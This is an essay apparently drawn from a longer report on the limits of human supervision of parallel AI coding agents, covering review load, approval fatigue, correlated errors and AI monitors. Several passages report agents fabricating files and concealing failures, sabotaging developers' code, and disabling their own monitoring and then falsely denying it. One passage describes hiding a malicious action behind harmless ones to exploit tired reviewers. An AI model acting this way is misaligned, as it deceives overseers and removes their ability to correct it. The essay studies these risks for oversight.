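His working method helps explain the number. For a two-hour session with three agents, he gives each a task whose result he can review in 30 minutes, so reviewing all three takes 90 minutes. A fourth agent would bring the review time to two hours, as long as the session itself.

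Rémy Duthu, in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (2026), describes how quickly such a limit can change. Duthu works at Mergify, which sells software for merging code. In March he wrote that he had capped himself at two agents because a third was too much. By 8 June he was running up to a dozen and felt less frazzled. The agents could now finish more tasks without help, and a new screen listed which sessions were waiting for him. He also named and pinned his sessions after losing hours looking for old ones.

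He says the limit is now how many agents need him within the same five minutes, which is almost never more than two. If he has ten sessions and each needs him once an hour, at random, the chance that three or more need him in a given five minutes is about 4%. If each needed him every 15 minutes, the chance would be about 70%.

These accounts all come from enthusiasts, none of whom counted the mistakes they missed. Duthu's dozen also included many small chores, such as rejecting invalid characters in a settings file. Osmani says that two agents on difficult design problems can tire him more than four on routine ones.

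Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 American workers in January 2026. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI had at some point felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing too much of it. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives self-reported productivity scores on a five-point scale, which rose from 3.3 with one tool to 4.1 with three, then fell to 3.7 with four or more, about the same as with two. Fortune (2026) wrote that productivity "plummeted" among people with four or more tools, but the drop in these scores is smaller than that suggests. The survey can't confirm Osmani's limit, because a person with four AI tools may not be supervising four agents.

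### How many agents people actually run

Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analysed 30 days of data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At their busiest, 84% of users had one or two agents running, 11.4% had three, and 4.7% had four or more. Users ran more than one agent for only 6.1% of all active time, so the average number running at once was barely above one. Even users who had reached four agents spent over 80% of their active time with just one.

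Jellyfish Research could not count the helper agents that a session starts by itself, and sessions waiting for a person probably don't count as active. Duthu's dozen might therefore look like two or three in this data. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people chosen for their experience. They most commonly ran three sessions, and at most three to eight on their own computers. One also sent small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

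Short runs may explain much of this. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code run lasts about 45 seconds before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. If reading the result and replying takes another 45 seconds, the fan-out formula gives two agents. The 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If runs last 45 minutes and reading and replying takes five, the formula gives ten agents.

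Anthropic also found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Newer users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information.

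### Six tasks in twenty minutes

Long and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with sixteen developers, nearly all of them still learning to run agents in parallel. The developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks on each of two projects. They used an ordinary setup for one project and ParallelPilot, the software from the Amelia example, for the other. ParallelPilot plans which tasks can run together, logs each session and shows all the agents on one dashboard.

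| | Ordinary setup | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. People finished tasks 63% faster, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. One participant preferred the ordinary setup, partly because the tool's summaries led them to think less hard about the code.

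The experiment did not include reviewing or merging. If each finished task had also needed five minutes of review, the average participant would have spent about 37 minutes on 4.19 tasks with the ordinary setup and 42 minutes on 5.69 tasks with ParallelPilot. The gain in speed would have shrunk from about 60% to 20%.

The results also cannot show how many agents are too many, because participants chose their own number. No one seems to have run an experiment that gives people two, four or eight agents and counts the faults they let through, as researchers have done with simulated robots. Timing the work is also hard, and METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, said in February that its measurements of time per task were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

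### Approving without reading

For most of this period, Claude Code by default asked permission before each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A high rate is expected because most requests are harmless, but the company suspected that many people had stopped reading the requests.

In one experiment, 1,053 hired professional testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

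The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Having both check every command would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point but would have constantly interrupted the person.

The comparison should be discounted somewhat because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The test also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), but users had chosen their own mode and may have used each for different work. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

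People do read some things before approving them. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, whereas a short command can hide what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but permits anything in the script. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information to judge.

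Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the check when they were short of time, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the agent.

### Finished work waiting for review

Reviewing code gets harder as agents produce more of it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the analytics company Faros AI gathered from over 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests. The average pull request was 154% larger, review time rose by 91%, and bugs rose by 9%. These teams may have differed from others in more than their use of AI, and the review time may include waiting.

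Duthu had the same problem on a smaller scale. In three weeks his agents closed about thirty minor issues that nobody had found time for, which gave his teammates more to review. He admits that some of those issues may not have been worth fixing, in which case he took a reviewer's attention for work the team didn't need.

Reviewers may also become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues think was mostly time in a queue.

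They interpret this as habit under a growing workload. Better code could also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study didn't measure quality directly. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written code. This is compatible with Yu's finding, though the trend looks opposite. Yu's data end in July 2025, about when the decline began, and a project can make sure that somebody looks at every change while its busiest reviewers look less closely.

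Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

Direct evidence on missed defects is limited. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the code. The study doesn't show whether developers miss more sabotage when they run more agents.

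### Ways to supervise more agents

The simplest way to help supervisors is to give agents separate workspaces. Of Long and colleagues' 14 interviewees, 11 divided the work so that agents wouldn't change the same things. One had learned that untangling overlapping changes could take longer than doing the tasks one after another. Long and colleagues also cite a test in which tools that were better at finding dependencies between tasks finished the work about twice as fast and passed 14% more of the checks.

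Tests can take over some of the checking. Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), has agents prove the routine part of their work with a passing test or a screenshot, and saves his attention for what needs judgement. Duthu sends code to other agents for review before a colleague sees it. The reviewing agents start without the history of the session, so they don't share the first agent's assumptions. He can't prove that they catch what a careful person would, and everything at his company still gets a human review.

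Some developers have agents manage other agents. In January 2026 the software company Cursor described a project in which hundreds of agents worked for nearly a week on a new web browser. Planning agents created the tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. Together the agents wrote over a million lines of code. The first version had no build instructions and failed its automatic checks. After some fixes, Willison got it to run, and it displayed readable pages with obvious glitches.

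A project organised this way is closer to one unit than to hundreds, as a drone swarm is. It also relies on a good automatic test of success, which web browsers have in their large public test suites. According to Willison, a team at the security company StrongDM has gone further and lets no human look at the code. That ends the queue for human review, but any fault the automatic checks miss goes into the product.

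Automatic approval is the most widespread of these tools. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the most active developers may have been the first to adopt it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai who runs three or four sessions in this mode and checks in when needed. When an agent's work affects other teams, he goes back to approving it himself.

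All of these increase the number of agents one person can run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting the reviewer's load instead. An organisation would set a maximum amount of review per person, and when the queue exceeded it, the system would pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The system would also insert known errors into the queue to check whether reviewers catch them. Osmani similarly recommends that individuals start only as many agents as they can properly review.

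*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have not established which actions should need a person's approval, especially when that person supervises many agents at once.

### Outside software

Software work accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API in early 2026. Customer service, sales and finance each made up a few per cent at most, and there is correspondingly little evidence about how people supervise agents in those fields.

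Research work seems to cause similar trouble. Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial in which people used three research agents at once and struggled with the amount of information the agents produced. In separate one-week trials, people organised events with several agents, and software that tracked the agents' progress reduced the time people spent on review.

In the January survey, 26% of workers in marketing and 18% in software development reported the fatigue that the researchers call brain fry, according to ITPro. The survey doesn't explain the difference, but one possibility is that a developer can run a test on an agent's code, while somebody has to read an advertisement to judge whether it is good.

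## Which lessons from fleets hold for AI agents

There is no measured limit on how many AI agents one person can supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. It also notes that in human organisations, the number of people one manager oversees varies with the goal and the field. The number of trucks or robotaxis one person can supervise depends on conditions that AI agents only partly meet, so a figure such as the mine controller's 25 trucks may not apply to agents.

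### A robotaxi, a coding agent and an agent on live systems

The table compares a robotaxi with two kinds of agent. One writes code in its own copy of a program. The other can change live systems, such as a company's customer database or payment system.

| | Robotaxi | Coding agent with its own copy | Agent on live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it detect that it needs help? | Usually | Not reliably | Not reliably |
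| Can it stop safely? | Usually, but not in a fast lane | Almost always | Not halfway through a change |
| Are its tasks alike? | Mostly | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| How long does a person need to judge a problem? | Seconds | Minutes or hours | Minutes or hours |
| Are failures independent? | Usually, but not in a blackout | Less so if agents share a model or instructions | Less so if agents share a model or instructions |
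| Can a person undo its actions? | Not a collision | Yes, until the code is in use | Often not |

A coding agent is easier to stop than a robotaxi. It can wait an hour for an answer without blocking an ambulance, and if its work is bad, the developer can delete the copy it worked on. An agent on live systems has neither advantage. If a supervisor stops it after it has moved 60,000 of 100,000 customer records to a new database, the records are split between two places, so stopping it has created a new problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible.

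Both kinds of agent are worse than a robotaxi at detecting their own problems. The Northrop loom stopped when a thread broke, but an agent can deliver wrong work and report success. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by presenting unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones or fabricating files. A supervisor who only answers requests, as robotaxi staff do, would miss all of these failures. Someone also has to check finished work, so the supervisor's workload grows with the amount the agents produce.

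Checking an agent's work also takes longer than checking a vehicle. A remote assistant can recognise a parked van at a glance, but a reviewer has to work out what the agent was trying to do and whether it succeeded. According to research cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), human oversight is hardest to scale where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. Better models may not shorten these checks. When the research group METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reaching that judgement still required someone to read the designs.

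### Longer runs and longer reviews

Suppose a coding agent works for 40 minutes and a person then needs 8 minutes to review the result. By the fan-out formula, one person can handle 40/8 + 1 = 6 agents. Switching between agents also takes minutes, according to Osmani. If each switch takes 3 minutes, each run needs 11 minutes of the person's time, and fan-out falls to 40/11 + 1, or about 4.6. Keeping the person below 70% utilisation lowers that to 3.2, close to the three or four agents that some practitioners give as their limit.

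More capable agents can work longer before they need anyone, but longer runs usually leave more to review:

| Length of run | Review | Fan-out | Fan-out with 3-minute switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 | 4.6 |
| 240 minutes | 48 minutes | 6 | 5.7 |
| 240 minutes | 16 minutes | 16 | 13.6 |
| 240 minutes | 80 minutes | 4 | 3.9 |

In the second row, runs are six times longer and reviews grow in proportion, so fan-out stays at 6 and the only gain is that the person switches less often. In the third row, the review only doubles, perhaps because good tests cover most of the work, and fan-out rises to 16. In the last row, the review grows tenfold because the parts of a large change affect one another, so one person can supervise fewer of the more capable agents. Apart from the saving on switches, a person can supervise more agents only when review grows more slowly than the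 work.

One person can supervise fewer agents when the agents work faster. If each agent finishes the same job in 20 minutes instead of 40, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5, ignoring the time spent switching between agents. The person can still review 7.5 jobs an hour but needs fewer agents to produce them. Olsen and Wood's fast robots had a smaller fan-out than their slow ones for much the same reason, so a small fan-out doesn't necessarily mean the agents are bad.

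The largest gain would come from agents that reliably reported their own problems. If agents flagged one run in ten and the person could safely ignore the rest, review would average 0.8 minutes per run, and fan-out would be 51. But if 2% of the unflagged runs contained a serious error, those 51 agents would produce more than one serious error an hour in runs that nobody reviewed.

The formula should also count the person's work before and after the review. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a robot may seem independent only because its designers spend so much time reprogramming it, and they counted that time as interaction. Five minutes spent writing instructions for each run would raise the person's share from 11 minutes to 16 and lower fan-out to 3.5.

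Reviews miss some errors, which the person has to repair later. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models teams that use AI assistance, finds that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the job by hand. Suppose a job takes 30 minutes by hand and its review takes 8, but one result in five later needs an hour of repair. The average is 8 + 12 = 20 minutes, so the AI helps. If two in five need repair, the average rises to 32 minutes, and the team would do better working by hand.

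Even when AI saves time on average, jobs may wait longer. Suppose one person receives an average of one job an hour, at random times. By hand, each job takes exactly 30 minutes and waits an average of 15 minutes before the person starts it. With AI, nine jobs in ten take 8 minutes, and the tenth takes 158 minutes because it needs a long repair. The average job then takes 23 minutes of work but waits about 35 minutes, because other jobs queue behind the repairs.

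### Why a time horizon is not a neglect time

METR's time horizon is a widely quoted measure of how capable agents are. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. This does not show that a supervisor can leave such an agent alone for 27 hours.

The 27 hours are the time a skilled person would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures a task's difficulty and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working at six times human speed would finish a 27-hour task in four and a half hours.

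The agent also succeeds at such a task only half the time, which few supervisors would accept. One of METR's researchers wrote in January that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that the group's tests cannot measure horizons at 99% reliability (METR (2026)). Most of the tests have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole.

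A time horizon also leaves out the time a person spends on each intervention, which is part of the fan-out formula. The January post warns that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, each requiring more human labour. If each intervention takes twice as long, the supervisor is as busy as before. Someone who mistakes the horizon for a neglect time would also leave agents alone for too long, and Perkins and colleagues found that this kind of misjudgement lowers actual fan-out.

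### Queues, spare capacity and surges

The mathematics of the weaving shed applies to agents with hardly any changes. An agent that has finished or asked a question stands idle until the person is free, like a stopped loom. If runs last 40 minutes on average, and reviewing and switching take 11, with both varying at random as in Palm's model, the results are:

| Agents | Person busy | Mean wait | Jobs reviewed per hour |
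|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 5.5 minutes | 3.2 |
| 4 | 73% | 10 minutes | 4.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 15 minutes | 4.5 |
| 6 | 91% | 22 minutes | 5.0 |

Going from four agents to six adds one job an hour but more than doubles the wait. A waiting coding agent costs very little, so on these figures alone a developer might as well run six. Spare capacity matters here mainly because a reviewer who is busy 91% of the time has few pauses and a strong temptation to skim.

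Surges will happen with agents too. If someone breaks a shared piece of code, the tests of every agent that uses it may fail within minutes. If one person supervises six agents and spends 11 minutes on each, the last one waits 55 minutes. Coding agents can pause without blocking anyone's way, unlike the robotaxis that stopped in traffic during the San Francisco blackout. For agents working on live systems, someone needs to decide in advance which ones to pause and which requests to handle first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to affect outsiders. It also says reviewers need the authority to stop agents and roll back their actions.

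Connection delay seldom matters for agents, though it was a major reason for separating remote driving from remote assistance. A delay of 250 milliseconds is less than a two-thousandth of an 11-minute review. A database agent may take hundreds of actions during that delay, but a faster connection would hardly help because the person could not read them quickly enough. Olsen and Goodrich noted that techniques developed for robots with slow links also let people neglect the robots for longer. Limits on what an agent may do alone are similarly useful because they work without a quick human response.

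### When copies share a mistake

Looms of the same make break their threads at different times, but copies of one AI model that receive the same ambiguous instruction may well misread it in the same way.

METR gives AI agents six independent attempts at each task, and its results suggest that failures often repeat. An agent based on GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the agent's time horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have failed all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Asking the same agent again is therefore a poor way to check its work.

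Shared mistakes change how a supervisor should review. Suppose 20 agents make the same change to 20 similar programs, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If errors are independent, one program is wrong on average, and a person who checks only two will probably miss it. If instead all the agents make the same mistake or none does, there is a 5% chance that all 20 programs are wrong, and checking one is enough to find out, provided the reviewer recognises the mistake. When that happens, all 20 need repair at once, and if the agents were working on live systems, the damage has already been done in all of them.

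A second model is a better check than a second copy, but less independent than it looks. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. With no correlation, both models accept 0.5% of false claims, so the second misses one in 20 of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5%, and the second misses a quarter of the first model's errors.

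Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations for 15 models with downloadable weights. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate checker mattered more. The models judged fixed claims, and their errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

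Software can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answer, by checking for contradictions. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both are wrong about one of the claims. This check can't detect the error if both models consistently accept only the false claim.

Adding more AI judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, made from five small models with two kinds of prompt each. Those ten judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, according to the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation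 of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and by the same formula they provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Those three still reached the most accurate majority verdicts, at 93.3% correct, compared with 91.5% for a more varied group of eleven. A company may therefore prefer the three strong judges, as long as it doesn't treat their agreement as three separate confirmations. Shared mistakes may become a bigger problem as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

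### Agents that check other agents

If human review is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to have AI do most of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can look for mistakes and unauthorised actions, then trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

Using a monitor to choose which actions a person reviews could save a lot of time. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the monitor catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A person then has about 108 actions to read instead of 10,000. At a minute each, that takes under two hours instead of 167. The person still has to find the eight real problems among about 100 false alarms, but that is far easier than finding ten among 10,000.

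There is some evidence that this works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which layers of monitors let weaker models oversee stronger agents. Sending people only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, though that figure comes from one comparison at one setting. Anthropic's classifier also stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, and even an imperfect AI monitor can do better than a person who has stopped reading.

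*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that AI agents used as monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. The second objection doesn't apply to a monitor that can block an action before it happens, but the first is harder to answer because a deceptive document that misleads an agent may also mislead its monitor.

An agent may also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents weakened their own monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for the AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

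AI supervision will probably raise spans most where the check is a different kind of task from the work. A test that runs the code, or a permission the agent cannot change, doesn't depend on a second model having better judgement than the first, whereas a second opinion on a legal argument or a business plan does. If one AI reviewer settled four runs in five, the person in the earlier example would spend an average of 2.2 minutes per run instead of 11, and fan-out would rise from 4.6 to 19. Whether that is an improvement depends on which errors the AI reviewer misses. A person who sees only the other fifth of runs would never find those errors, so someone needs to check a random sample of the runs the AI has approved.

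### Reviewers who tire

More review can make a system less safe if it wears out the reviewer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a person who reviews an agent's actions. The reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of those that needed to be stopped or approved got through unchecked. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions skipped review.

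The result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test it on people. The assumption that the reviewer starts out perfect is also generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. But the simulation shows how an attacker could exploit a very cautious system. If the system sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones gets through 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the reviewer is still fresh and catches the malicious action.

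Which actions to send to a supervisor depends partly on the reviewer's judgment. Turan had an AI model play three different reviewers and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Two supervisors with identical agents could therefore have very different workloads. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the choice as a balance between the burden of interrupting a person and the risk of letting the agent act alone.

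Mitchell and colleagues connect this to a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues think supervising agents wears down the skills it requires in the same way. Approvals from tired supervisors may also make later agents worse, if developers train them on those approvals as signs of good work.

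Several of their remedies would be familiar in a control room: enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and splitting long jobs into shifts for several people. Others are better suited to supervising agents. A reviewer can write down a judgement before seeing the agent's answer, or regularly do the underlying work without AI. The person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it, which rules out many developers who review their own agents. A reviewer who misses planted errors can get a break or retraining.

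The proposals come from research on other kinds of automation, and nobody has tested the whole set on people who supervise agents. They also have drawbacks. Measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much.

### What the law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants but not ordinary coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the article requires that people can watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

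Article 14 doesn't limit how many systems one person can supervise, unlike the German ordinance, which limits a remote driver to one car. But a person responsible for more agents than they can follow doesn't really have these abilities. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that even one agent already does too much, too fast, for the person legally responsible for it to follow.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, treats the duty to review agents' actions as a staffing problem. It compares the average wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the review comes too late, and the company has to add staff, send reviewers fewer requests or forbid that kind of action.

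Suppose requests arrive at random, one reviewer needs an average of three minutes for each, and an action can be reversed for ten minutes. At ten requests an hour, the average wait is three minutes, and about 9% of requests wait longer than ten. At 15 an hour, the average wait is nine minutes, still under the limit, but about a third of requests wait longer than ten, so those actions become irreversible before anyone looks at them. A company that checked only the average would think it had met the duty.

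*SARC* therefore also requires the system to refuse an action if nobody can review it in time. This gives an agent on live systems something like a robotaxi's safe stop, but only where doing nothing is harmless. If an agent asks permission to disconnect a server that hackers are stealing data from, refusing by default lets the theft continue. The company would have to authorise such actions in advance or keep someone available to review them.
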